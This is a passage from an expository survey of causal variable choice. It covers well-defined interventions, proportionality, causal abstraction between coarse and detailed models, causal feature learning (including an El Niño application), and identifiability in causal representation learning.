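More detail doesn't always settle what an intervention means. As a binary counterpart to the particles that Spirtes described, let A and B be switches at the two ends of a staircase, and let C be true when they differ. If both switches are down, "make C true" could equally naturally mean flipping A or flipping B. The choice doesn't matter if the switches control only a lamp that lights when they differ, but it does matter if A also runs a fan.

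As with the particles, the instruction "set C" becomes definite once we pair C with A or with B. If we hold A fixed, it means flipping B, and if we hold B fixed, it means flipping A. Total cholesterol is ambiguous because it leaves out information, whereas each of these pairs fully describes the switches. Both pairs make the instruction unambiguous, so we cannot choose between them by requiring unambiguous interventions.

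### Obesity and well-defined interventions

Hernán and Taubman argued in 2008 that reducing obesity, like changing total cholesterol, has no single effect on mortality, because the effect depends on how it is done. For example, they expected mortality to be lower in a trial that reduced obesity through exercise than in one that reduced it through diet. They concluded that research meant to inform policy may do better to study habits than obesity itself.

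Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, replies that results can be inconsistent for two different reasons. On Dong's account, an intervention on X is well-defined for studying an effect on Y if it meets two conditions:

1. X would have a reasonably definite effect on Y under an ideal intervention, which changes Y only by changing X.
2. Researchers can work out that effect from the intervention they actually have, directly or indirectly.

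Total cholesterol fails the first condition when its parts have opposite effects, because even a perfect intervention on the total would not determine the risk. Obesity may fail only the second, because exercise improves health in ways that don't involve weight.

Suppose that losing a certain amount of weight cuts the risk of death by 2 percentage points, and that exercise cuts it by another 3 points at any weight. The risk then falls by 5 points in the exercise trial and, if the diet has no side effects, by 2 points in the diet trial. If researchers know from other studies what exercise does at constant weight, they can subtract it and get 2 points in both trials. No similar subtraction would give total cholesterol a definite effect.

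Dong doesn't claim that obesity meets the first condition. Whether it does depends on whether excess body fat leads to disease in a fairly uniform way, which is a question for physiology. But the disagreement between the two trials doesn't show that obesity fails the condition. Dong adds that obesity is easier to monitor than exercise and eating habits, and may be a better variable for explaining health outcomes or forecasting a country's mortality.

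The statistician Paul Holland has a stricter criterion: something can be a cause only if it could in principle be a treatment in an experiment. This excludes obesity, but also a body's mass and chemical composition, so Dong rejects it as too restrictive.

Dong is more cautious about race, because people disagree about what it is. Changing someone's race might mean changing some of their genes, changing both their genes and their upbringing, or, if race is a matter of descent, changing their ancestors' race. These interventions could have very different effects. One philosopher has proposed imagining a society with two racial groups that are alike in every other respect relevant to wages, so that only race could explain a wage gap. Dong replies that "race" in that society may no longer be what researchers wanted to study. More data on the same variable would not remove this ambiguity, because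 people first have to decide what "race" means.

### Detecting an ill-defined variable

Researchers in the 1950s might not have known that total cholesterol had parts with different effects. Casini and colleagues show that standard search methods, applied to the researchers' data, would have produced the wrong graph with no sign of the problem.

In the model by Spirtes and Scheines, HDL causes disease 1 and LDL causes disease 2. Suppose a researcher measures both diseases and total cholesterol, but neither HDL nor LDL. The two diseases are independent in the whole population. Among people with medium total cholesterol, however, someone without disease 1 probably has low HDL and therefore high LDL. With the figures in the original example, the chance of disease 2 in this group is about 0.78 for people without disease 1 and 0.49 for people with it.

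If two variables are independent overall but dependent among people with the same value of a third variable, the third is normally a common effect of the other two. The algorithm therefore draws disease 1 → total ← disease 2, so the diseases appear to cause the cholesterol level.

Casini and colleagues detect the mistake by examining the noise terms. In their framework, every variable with a causal mechanism has its own noise term, so a real common effect of the two diseases would have one. The total has none because it is HDL plus LDL, and every noise term that affects it also affects one of the diseases. Independent component analysis, which separates measurements into independent sources, can recover which noise terms affect which variables if the noise isn't normally distributed. Casini and colleagues prove that if the data show the misleading pattern and the middle variable has no noise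 term of its own, then that variable is ill-defined.

The test works only if the right neighbouring variables are measured. Suppose the researcher has data only on total cholesterol, disease 1 and dairy consumption, which raises LDL in the example. No effect of LDL is then measured, so some disturbances affect only the total. The method can show only that the total may be ill-defined, and three ways of connecting it to disease 1 remain possible. The test would presumably also work poorly for a real effect with almost no noise.

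Their definition is relative to a set of variables. The total is well-defined in a set that contains only the total and dairy consumption, because it is a legitimate effect of dairy consumption. Adding disease 1 to the set makes the total ill-defined.

### Too fine and too coarse

In the first case, total cholesterol is too coarse a description of what causes heart disease. Descriptions can also be too fine. In an example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one. "It pecked because the thing was red" seems a better explanation than "it pecked because the thing was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson thing too.

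Woodward's principle of proportionality is meant to explain this preference. A good description of a cause accurately shows when the effect would have been different, and leaves out distinctions that make no difference to it. "Red or not red" matches "peck or no peck" exactly. "Scarlet or not scarlet" wrongly implies that the pigeon would not have pecked at crimson. A variable with a value for every shade makes no false prediction, but most of its distinctions don't affect whether the pigeon pecks.

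Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that the principle is too weak as stated and that repairing it makes it too strong. If a variable's only values are scarlet and cyan, every change in it also changes the pecking, so the principle gives no reason to prefer red. Requiring the values to cover every circumstance that would bring about the effect or its absence would fix this. But if the pigeon would also peck when tickled or offered food, the best variable would then be "red, or tickled, or offered food". Almost every event would have a similarly unwieldy best explanation, unlike anything scientists actually offer. Franklin-Hall attributes the problem to the theory's accepting anything that can vary as a variable.

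McDonald answers the scarlet-and-cyan objection by requiring a variable's values to cover all the relevant possibilities for a property. The two-colour variable fails this test for ordinary objects, which could be beige, but it would pass near a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. McDonald also requires separate variables for things that can occur together. This seems to rule out the lumped variable, since someone can tickle a pigeon while showing it something red.

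Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, argues against the lumped variable from the purpose of explanation, which on Woodward's theory is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. "Because it was red" identifies what to change, whereas "because it was red, or tickled, or offered food" leaves open which of the three was present. This is a convincing reason to reject the lumped variable. If we cared only about pecking, a demand for unambiguous interventions would not rule the variable out, because it has the same effect on pecking however someone sets it, like the total in the second cholesterol case. It is ambiguous only for other outcomes, such as how much the pigeon eats.

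Proportionality may also be less demanding than Yablo's example suggests. In an example from Shapiro and Sober, Y equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. It would be odd to call "X was 3" a worse explanation than "X was 3 or 22". According to Blanchard, Woodward responded by dropping the requirement to leave out distinctions that make no difference. Under the revised principle, "red or not red" and the full list of shades are equally acceptable.

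Philosophers also disagree about whether proportionality is a condition on being a cause or only on explaining well. If it is a condition on causes, "drinking hemlock killed Socrates" looks false, because eating hemlock would have killed him too. McDonald defends the condition on causes by saying that people who make this claim are comparing drinking hemlock with consuming none. The claim can then be true, but the right variable depends on which alternatives the speaker has in mind.

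### Adding variables can reverse a verdict

A set of variables can be too small to identify the right cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. In a model that records only who throws, the two throws play the same role, so both count as causes. If we add variables for whose rock hits the intact bottle, only Suzy's throw counts. The added variables correct the verdict, and we might expect it to stay the same as we add more detail.

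In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2018) shows that it need not. The result concerns actual causation, or whether one event caused another on a particular occasion. Under the definition Halpern uses, an event A caused an event B if there are circumstances, possibly different from the real ones, in which B depends on A. The definition also requires that when A happens, B still happens even if only some of those circumstances hold.

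Start with two unrelated events, both of which happen. For example, A could be a bodyguard putting an antidote into harmless coffee, and B the drinker's survival. A did not cause B. The construction then goes as follows:

1. Add a variable X, which is normally 1. B now fails if A and X are both 0. (X = 0 could mean that the coffee is poisoned.) When X is 0, B depends on A, so A becomes a cause of B.
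2. Add a variable Y, which normally copies X. Without A, B now fails only if X and Y are both 0. With A, B fails if X is 1 and Y is 0. To make B depend on A, we have to set both X and Y to 0. But if we then keep only Y at 0, B fails even though A happens. This violates the safeguard, so A stops being a cause.
3. Add another pair of variables in the same way. The first makes A a cause again, and the second reverses the verdict once more.

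This can continue forever. Each new model makes the same predictions as the previous one about how all the old variables behave under every intervention on them, but the verdict alternates.

Halpern's remedy is to disregard circumstances that are less normal than what happened. If it is abnormal for the added variables to depart from the values their equations give them, adding them can never turn a single event that isn't a cause into one. A combination of events can still become a cause, but the verdict can't go from yes to no and back to yes. Halpern acknowledges that this assumption is strong but says it is often reasonable, since the things we leave out of a model usually take their expected values.

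The remedy also requires the modeller to defend a choice about what counts as normal. "Normal" can mean what usually happens, or what morality or an institution's rules require. In an experiment that Halpern and Hitchcock report, a university department allowed administrative assistants to take pens but prohibited faculty from doing so. People were more likely to treat a professor's taking a pen as a cause than an assistant's, even though the situations were otherwise similar.

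One might try to avoid such problems by defining causation without mentioning a set of variables. Woodward's 2003 definition was relative to such a set, but in 2008 Woodward removed this relativity from the most general notion of a cause. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) argues for keeping it. The theory is supposed to help people reason about how they could change things. To do so, they must distinguish the parts of a system they might act on from the processes that would count as acting on them, and from background conditions they treat as beyond control. They make these distinctions partly by choosing variables.

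Suppose an engineer throws a switch that sends a train down the left of two tracks, which rejoin before the station. If the model's only variables are the switch and the train's arrival, throwing the switch makes no difference to the arrival. If the model also includes a variable for whether the right track is blocked, throwing the switch can make a difference. A passenger may reasonably leave that variable out, but someone responsible for keeping both tracks clear needs to include it.

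### What the criteria leave open

The criteria can leave more than one acceptable set of variables for a given purpose, even when the purpose specifies the effects someone cares about, the actions available and the possibilities worth considering. For example, if only heart disease matters, and it depends only on total cholesterol, then total cholesterol gives the right answer, and so do HDL and LDL together. The total is cheaper to measure, but the pair would also help if someone later asked about disease 1.

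The criteria can also conflict. Dong notes that coarse variables tend to have less uniform effects, but cover more cases and make simpler models. Biodiversity is one example. Diverse ecosystems tend to be more stable, but two equally diverse habitats can differ in stability because their species interact differently. Biodiversity may still be a useful cause if an ecologist compares only habitats with similar interactions. For a wider comparison, the ecologist would need to include the interactions. There is no general rule for how much variation in the effect is too much.

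Which variables serve a given purpose depends on the system, so having a purpose doesn't justify every choice of variables. In the first cholesterol case, a doctor who wants to prevent heart disease needs to know more than the total cholesterol a drug will produce, even if the total is convenient to measure.

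## Coarse variables: several sound causal models of one system

Adding a person's HDL and LDL levels gives their total cholesterol, but the two levels can't be recovered from the total. Total cholesterol therefore discards information, unlike a redescription such as the sum and difference of two particles' positions. Many scientific variables also discard information. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) notes that a litre of gas contains about $10^{22}$ molecules, and physicists usually describe the gas by its temperature and pressure. If the molecular model and the temperature model both correctly predict what happens when someone heats the gas, both are sound, even though the temperature model contains far less detail.

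*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines redescription and coarsening within one framework. In a redescription, each state of one model matches exactly one state of the other. In a coarsening, several detailed states correspond to one coarse state, as when many arrangements of voltages in a computer's hardware carry out the same line of assembly code.

Geiger and colleagues prove that a model and its redescription always make the same causal predictions if the definition of an intervention is wide enough. Their definition includes changes such as "set the tens digit to 9", which turns 347 into 397 and 812 into 892. This sets one variable to 9 if each digit is a variable, but it is an odd instruction if the whole number is the variable, because the new value depends on the old one. Coarse models, unlike redescriptions, can disagree with the detailed model, so we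 can test whether they agree.

### Two routes to the same prediction

The test compares two calculations. Let L be the detailed model and H the coarse one. A map τ assigns a coarse state to each detailed state, and a map ω assigns a coarse intervention to each detailed intervention. Write L(u, i) for the state that L predicts when the noise terms have the values u and someone carries out intervention i. Then H is a causal abstraction of L if

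$$\tau\big(L(u,i)\big) = H\big(\tau_U(u),\,\omega(i)\big)$$

for every u and every intervention i on an agreed list, where $\tau_U$ translates the noise terms. On the left, we intervene in the detailed model and then coarsen the result. On the right, we coarsen the intervention first and then use the coarse model. In a probabilistic model, the two routes must give the same distribution.

Suppose two heaters warm two rooms. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the heaters' power in kilowatts, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be how many degrees warmer each room is than the air outside:

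$$R_1 := 2X_1 + 0.5X_2, \qquad R_2 := X_1 + 2.5X_2$$

The coarse model has only the total power $P = X_1 + X_2$ and the average warmth $T = (R_1 + R_2)/2$. Adding the two equations gives $R_1 + R_2 = 3X_1 + 3X_2$, so the coarse equation is T := 1.5P. For a total power of 4, it predicts an average warmth of 6 degrees. This is correct whether someone sets the heaters to 4 and 0, which makes the rooms 8 and 4 degrees warmer than outside, or to 1 and 3, which makes them 3.5 and 8.5 degrees warmer.

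Suppose a window in the second room is open, so that $R_2 := X_1 + 1.5X_2$. A kilowatt from the first heater still adds 3 degrees across the two rooms, but a kilowatt from the second adds only 2.

| Heater 1 | Heater 2 | Total power | Average, window closed | Average, window open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

With the window open, no equation for T in terms of P can be right in every row. "Set the total to 4" is now an ambiguous intervention, like "set total cholesterol to medium", which Rubenstein and colleagues use as their example of a failed transformation. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) describes the general problem. If two detailed interventions have different effects but τ maps them to the same coarse value, the coarse model cannot agree with both.

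Closing the window would fix the problem, and so would limiting how people can set the heaters. If a single dial controls both heaters and always splits the power equally, only the second row can occur, and T := 1.25P is exactly right. So whether a coarse model is sound depends on which interventions are possible as well as on the system.

### Who decides which interventions match

This dependence can make the test too easy to pass. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) compares a model in which $X_1$ causes $X_2$, by the rule $X_2 := X_1$, with a model in which the two variables are causally unrelated. Suppose the first model allows only interventions that set $X_1$, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. If ω matches these interventions, the models agree perfectly. Under the original definition by Rubenstein and colleagues,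 each model then counts as a transformation of the other, although only the first has an arrow. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a similar case in which a coarse model still passes after losing one of its causal relations.

Sofia had a similar problem when she decided which actions counted as interventions by whether they suited her model. Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ, so that ω can no longer be chosen freely. Each intervention leaves a set of states possible, and a detailed intervention counts as a coarse one only if τ maps its set exactly onto the coarse intervention's set. Setting the heaters to 1 and 3 therefore counts as setting the total to 4, but setting only the first heater to 1 doesn't count as setting the total to anything. They also require τ to map at least one detailed state to every coarse state. With these additions, the models with and without the arrow are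 no longer abstractions of each other, because setting $X_1$ in one has to match setting $X_1$ in the other.

The modeller may still have to leave some interventions off the list. In one of their examples, the detailed model contains an object's speed, height and mass, and the coarse model contains its kinetic and potential energy. Doubling only the mass doubles both energies. But any pair of energies is still possible at the new mass, given a suitable speed and height, so the derived rule treats "set the mass" as no intervention on the energies, and the coarse model wrongly predicts no change. The coarse model is sound if the list includes only interventions that set speed, height and mass together.

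Causal models of one system can be sound at several levels of detail. Beckers and Halpern imagine 99 voters and a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and the advertisements affect everyone in a group in the same way. The finer model has a variable for each voter and one for the total number of votes in favour. The coarser model has a variable for each group's total and one for who won. Both correctly predict the effect of running an advertisement. The coarser model cannot be used to predict what would happen if voter 3 voted yes, because this fixes one vote in a group without fixing the group's total. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a sound coarsening of a sound coarsening is itself sound, so a model can also be coarsened in stages.

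In this example, each coarse variable summarises its own cluster of detailed variables. Beckers and Halpern call such an abstraction constructive when it also supports every coarse intervention. Geiger and colleagues show that any constructive abstraction breaks down into three operations: leaving variables out, merging variables, and merging values of a variable. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) proposes a stricter notion, in which each mechanism in the coarse model must also correspond to a particular part of the detailed one.

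### Grouping states by their effects

The definition of causal abstraction can test a coarse model that someone has already proposed, but it doesn't say how to find one. Causal feature learning does this for a single cause and effect. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, start with images and a behaviour that the images may influence, such as whether an animal responds. The procedure has four steps:

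1. Choose the detailed cause, such as all the pixels of an image, and the outcome.
2. For each detailed state, find the probabilities of the outcome when someone sets the cause to that state.
3. Put two states in the same group exactly when these probabilities are the same.
4. Define a new variable with one value for each group.

In symbols, with x for a detailed state and y for an outcome, the rule in step 3 is

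$$x_1 \sim x_2 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad P(y \mid do(x_1)) = P(y \mid do(x_2)) \ \text{ for every } y$$

In the second case of the invented cholesterol figures, only the total matters for heart disease, so the procedure sorts the four combinations of HDL and LDL into three groups, with low, medium and high totals. In the first case, the four combinations all carry different risks, so the procedure merges none of them.

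The result is unique, because grouping states by their effect puts each state in exactly one group. A coarser variable would merge two states with different effects, which would make an intervention on it ambiguous. Any other variable with unambiguous interventions must split at least one group, and so separates states that have the same effect on the outcome. Once someone has chosen the detailed cause and the outcome, the variable defined by these groups satisfies the philosophers' principle of proportionality.

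But the same biology can give a different grouping when the outcome is different. For disease 1, which depends on HDL alone, the procedure returns two groups, high HDL and low HDL. Neither this grouping nor the previous one is a coarsening of the other. If a doctor cares about both diseases, all four states have different effects, so the procedure keeps them separate.

In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015) extend the method to cases in which nobody has defined the effect either. Two detailed effects go into the same group if they are equally probable after every intervention on the cause. They test this on 100 simulated neurons that are shown images. A horizontal bar makes half of the neurons fire in a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar makes the same neurons fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. As a distraction, the other neurons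 fall into a rhythm half the time, whatever the image.

The algorithm received 10,000 images with the resulting recordings. It estimated how probable each recording was after each image. It then grouped images with similar effects and recordings with similar causes, and merged groups that behaved alike. It recovered four kinds of image (one bar, the other bar, both, or neither) and four kinds of response. Grouping recordings that looked similar would have split each kind of response in two, because of the distracting neurons.

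Here too, the grouping depends on the question. If we care only about the pulse, we can group the images by whether they have a horizontal bar. "Has a vertical bar" would be a bad variable here, because the probability of a pulse is 0.8 or 0 depending on whether the image also has a horizontal bar. If we care only about whether the neurons give at least one of the two responses, we can group the images by their number of bars. The probability of at least one response is 0 with no bars, 0.8 with one and 0.96 with two.

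The groups are unique, but we can write them as variables in more than one way. Four groups can be the values of one variable, or the combinations of two variables with two values each, and there are three ways to choose such a pair. We had the same choice with the two staircase switches. For the images, "has a horizontal bar" and "has a vertical bar" are a natural pair, because each affects a response that the other doesn't. Chalupka and colleagues take such a split as a strong sign of two independent physical mechanisms, but they say that almost no systems can be split this way.

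*The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) derives the same groups as a special case of compressing a cause while keeping its influence on an effect. The paper contrasts this with causal representation learning, which looks for hidden variables that generated the data. Grouping by effect doesn't require such variables to exist.

### Learning the groups without an experiment for every state

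Because nobody can run an experiment on every possible image, Chalupka and colleagues prove a "causal coarsening theorem" about how much ordinary observation can contribute.

In their 2014 example, a horizontal bar in an image causes a behaviour, while a hidden factor makes a vertical bar appear and also makes the behaviour more likely. Both bars therefore help an observer predict the behaviour, but painting a vertical bar onto an image would not affect the behaviour. Grouping images by what they predict gives four groups, and grouping them by what they cause merges these four into two.

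The theorem states that, among all the models that produce a given observational grouping, those whose causal grouping cuts across it have measure zero. A model drawn at random from a smooth distribution would have zero probability of being one of them. A researcher can therefore group the states by observation, run one experiment for each group, and merge the groups that have the same effect. In the example, this takes four experiments, however many images there are.

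The exceptions are cases in which a hidden influence exactly cancels a real difference, so two images with different effects predict the behaviour equally well. The same kind of coincidence violates faithfulness. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, add that the theorem is reassuring only if we accept this way of measuring how common such cases are.

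*Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to the Pacific Ocean. El Niño is a warming of the eastern Pacific near the equator that recurs irregularly, every three to seven years, and La Niña is the corresponding cooling. The data are 13,140 maps of east–west wind and as many of sea temperature, covering 1979 to 2014, each with 495 grid points. A neural network learned to predict the temperature map from the wind map, and the algorithm grouped wind maps with similar predictions. It then grouped temperature maps by how typical they were of each group of wind maps.

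The researchers asked for four groups of each kind and gave the algorithm no information about past El Niño events. In one temperature group, about 75% of the maps were more than 0.5°C warmer than normal in the region that meteorologists use to define El Niño. In another, about 85% were more than 0.5°C colder, which matches La Niña. The El Niño group occurred only with unusually westerly winds near the equator, and made up about a quarter of the maps with such winds. A standard clustering method that grouped maps only by similarity had difficulty separating El Niño from La Niña as clearly, even with up to 16 groups.

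This is good evidence that El Niño is more than a convention about average temperatures in a rectangle of sea, since it emerges from the relation between wind and temperature. It is weaker evidence that the groups are causal. Nobody intervened on the wind, and sea temperature also affects the wind, but the theorem doesn't cover such feedback. The algorithm also compared average predictions instead of whole distributions, so it could merge two kinds of wind that lead to different distributions with the same average. The researchers also chose the number of groups, and when they asked for more, the algorithm divided El Niño into smaller groups.

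### Grouping by what someone wants

Kinney and Watson argue that equal effects are the wrong criterion for someone making a decision. Their invented example concerns smoking and age at death. The first four columns of figures give the probability of dying at each age after an intervention on smoking. The last column gives the expected utility, calculated from the scores an imaginary person assigns to each combination of smoking habit and age at death.

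| Habit | Before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 | 1772.00 |
| Other brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 | 1729.32 |
| No smoking | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 | 1947.05 |

The original method produces two results that few people would want. It keeps Marlboro separate from other brands because of differences of at most 0.004, and it merges dying before 50 with dying at 90 or later because the two are equally probable for each habit.

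Kinney and Watson's variant uses the utilities instead. It groups two values of the cause together if both give the highest expected utility or if neither does. It groups two outcomes together only if the person values them equally for every value of the cause. The habits then reduce to smoking and not smoking, and the four ages at death stay separate. The grouping is again unique, but it depends on the person's preferences. For someone who enjoyed Marlboro enough to make it the best option, the groups would be "Marlboro" and "anything else", which includes both other brands and not smoking.

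The variant treats all options except the best as equivalent, so it would put a fatal poison in the same "not best" group as Marlboro. That is fine for someone who can choose the best option, but it wouldn't help someone who can't stop smoking compare the others. "Choose something that isn't best" is also a thoroughly ambiguous intervention, so the variable can guide one decision but doesn't predict what the other options would do.

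### Coarse models that are nearly right

Exact coarse variables are rare. In the El Niño paper, Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that the strict conditions for merging any states at all also have measure zero, so scientists who use coarse variables must be assuming that the conditions hold approximately. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, make this precise. Instead of requiring the two routes to agree, they measure the distance d between the two predictions and take the worst case:

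$$\max_{u,\,i}\; d\Big(\tau\big(L(u,i)\big),\; H\big(\tau_U(u),\omega(i)\big)\Big) \le \alpha$$

When α = 0, this reduces to the exact definition. With the window open, the model T := 1.25P is wrong by at most 1 degree if the total power never exceeds 4 kilowatts. It is therefore acceptable for someone who can tolerate an error of 1 degree, but not for someone who needs accuracy to within half a degree.

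The researcher also chooses the distance. One person may care about errors in predicted height and another may not, so they can disagree about which coarse model is better even if they agree on all the facts. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* leaves the choice open for this reason.

Judging a coarse model by its worst-case error can be too pessimistic. When someone sets a room to 70°F, nobody expects the heater to make one corner very hot and leave the rest cold, although that could produce the right average. Beckers and colleagues therefore let the modeller assign a probability to each way of carrying out a coarse intervention, and use those probabilities to average the error. Suppose the two heaters share the power equally nine times out of ten, and the first uses all of it the rest of the time. At 4 kilowatts, the expected error is then only 0.1 degrees. The coarse model is now sound partly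 because of how people usually act, and could stop being sound if they acted differently.

A low error is also weak evidence for a coarse model if nobody has disturbed the parts of the system that the model omits. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) includes interventions on omitted variables when it samples the error. In the heating example, this would mean opening and closing the window.

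Allowing some error also weakens the uniqueness result. Suppose three states give disease risks of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.38, and we allow merging states whose risks differ by no more than 0.05. We can merge the first two or the last two, but not all three. Both groupings are as coarse as the tolerance allows, so the cause, the outcome and the tolerance don't determine which one to use. This ambiguity arises because having nearly the same effect, unlike having exactly the same effect, doesn't sort states into separate groups. In practice the grouping comes from a clustering algorithm, and a different algorithm may group the states differently.

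## Identifiability: when data fix the hidden variables

Causal representation learning tries to recover the hidden variables z that the mixing function g turned into data. Unlike the images that causal feature learning groups, these variables have never been observed. They are identifiable if unlimited data and the stated assumptions would leave only one answer.

"One answer" has to allow for harmless changes. If $z_1$ is altitude in kilometres, a model that uses feet can produce exactly the same images, because g can absorb the conversion. Nothing in the images determines which variable should come first, either. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, therefore require the learned variables $\hat z$ to satisfy

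$$\hat z_i = h_i\big(z_{\pi(i)}\big), \qquad i = 1,\dots,n$$

Here π reorders the variables and each $h_i$ is a smooth, invertible function of a single variable. The learned graph must also have the same arrows as the true graph after the reordering. For the weather stations, recovering altitude in feet and temperature in Fahrenheit would count as a success, but recovering altitude and the anomaly would not, because the anomaly mixes altitude and temperature.

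Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that data from interventions cannot narrow the answer any further. Since the scale of each variable stays arbitrary, they conclude that a learned model cannot predict the exact outcome of an intervention. But the model preserves the strength of each arrow, if we measure strength by how much the joint distribution changes when we cut the arrow.

A weaker version, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, describe as often more realistic, recovers the variables only in blocks:

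$$\hat z_{B_k} = H_k\big(z_{B_{\pi(k)}}\big), \qquad k = 1,\dots,K$$

Each $H_k$ is invertible but can mix the variables inside a block. For example, the learned variables for a box's position might be its distance and direction from a corner instead of its horizontal and vertical coordinates, but they would not depend on its colour.

Blocks can still support interventions. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study coarse causal models in which each concept depends on one block and people always set whole blocks. They prove that an invertible change of variables is safe for every such model exactly when it changes variables only within blocks and then reorders the blocks. Their example of an unsafe change works like the two staircase switches. Replacing A with C, which is true when the switches differ, turns "set A to down" into "set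 C to whatever B is", which no longer gives C a fixed value.

### Rotating the hidden variables

Suppose two hidden variables are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. We can rotate them by any angle θ:

$$w_1 = \cos\theta\, z_1 - \sin\theta\, z_2, \qquad w_2 = \sin\theta\, z_1 + \cos\theta\, z_2$$

With θ = 30°, $w_1$ and $w_2$ each have variance 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, and their covariance is 0.433 − 0.433 = 0. So they are also independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. An image with z = (2, 1) has w = (1.23, 1.87), and a second mixing function that undoes the rotation and then applies g turns those values into the same image. The two models therefore produce identical data. Taking the sum and difference of the particles' positions is a rotation by 45°, apart from scale and sign.

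If the mixing is linear, non-normal variables can remove this freedom, as they did for the particles, but they don't help if g can be any smooth invertible function. Take two independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can stretch each one into a normal variable, rotate the pair, and squeeze the results back into the interval. If we rotate by 45°, the values (0.9, 0.5) become (0.82, 0.82). The new variables are also independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both of the old ones.

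Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any two or more independent hidden variables with a density, infinitely many invertible transformations preserve the joint distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one. A method trained only on unlabelled images therefore cannot identify which set of variables produced them.

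At the time, many researchers were training networks to compress images into a few independent variables, hoping these would match factors such as shape and colour. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six such methods. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method. Some models did separate the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify those models without labels. The theorem doesn't rule out success on real images, which may have structure that a suitable model can exploit. But that success would depend on an assumption, which researchers should state.

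Causal variables usually aren't independent, so a method that looks for independent variables may instead recover the noise terms of the causal model, which von Kügelgen and colleagues call a "spurious" solution.

### Changing one variable at a time

An intervention changes only the mechanisms it targets. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) explains that this creates the variation in the data that identifiability needs. Suppose a second dataset in the rotation example comes from an experiment that raises the mean of $z_1$ from 0 to 3. In the rotated description, the mean of $w_1$ rises by 2.6 and the mean of $w_2$ by 1.5. If we know that the experiment changed only one variable, we can reject the rotated pair.

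The same reasoning works for any smooth mixing function. Consider how much more probable a given image is in the second dataset than in the first. The function g stretches some regions of the hidden space and shrinks others, but it does so equally in both datasets, so its effect cancels. The density of $z_2$ cancels too. This leaves

$$\frac{p_{\text{second}}(x)}{p_{\text{first}}(x)} = \frac{\tilde p(z_1)}{p(z_1)} = e^{3z_1 - 4.5}$$

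An image with $z_1 = 2$ is about 4.5 times as probable in the second dataset as in the first, whatever the value of $z_2$. We can estimate this ratio from the images without knowing g. If another description also has independent variables, and the distribution of only one differs between the datasets, the ratio depends on that variable alone. That variable is therefore $z_1$, possibly on a different scale.

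Von Kügelgen and colleagues extend this argument to variables with causal relations among them. Their main theorem assumes:

- The hidden variables are real numbers generated by a causal model without loops, with independent noise terms, and the distribution is faithful to the graph. The learner knows how many variables there are.
- The mixing function is smooth, has a smooth inverse, and is the same in every dataset.
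- For each hidden variable, there are at least two datasets in which someone has perfectly intervened on that variable alone, in two different ways. A perfect intervention removes all influence of the variable's causes. The learner knows which datasets form a pair, but not which variable the pair targets.
- All densities are smooth and positive everywhere. The ratio of the two new densities in each pair always rises or always falls as the targeted variable increases.

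Any model that meets the same assumptions and reproduces all the datasets then has the true variables and graph, except that the variables may be in a different order and each may be transformed separately.

The pairs matter because the probability of a variable normally depends on its causes. Comparing two perfect interventions on the same variable removes that dependence, so the ratio again involves only one variable. With only two hidden variables, one intervention on each is enough if there is also a dataset without interventions and the original and new mechanisms aren't finely tuned to each other. The researchers conjecture that something similar holds for more variables.

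The learner knows more than the term "unknown interventions" suggests. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when each intervention targets a single variable, knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to a reordering of the variables. The order of hidden variables is arbitrary, so nothing more could be known about the targets.

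The weather stations show why the interventions have to be perfect. If the experiments change only how much the noise U varies, they change one mechanism in either description, the one for temperature in the first and the one for the anomaly in the second, so they can't rule out either the description by altitude and temperature or the one by altitude and the anomaly. Now suppose greenhouses keep the temperature at random values around 20 degrees at every altitude. This is a perfect intervention on temperature. A perfect intervention on the anomaly would make it independent of altitude, but in the greenhouses it rises by 6 degrees per kilometre, which rules out the second description.

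### Before-and-after pairs

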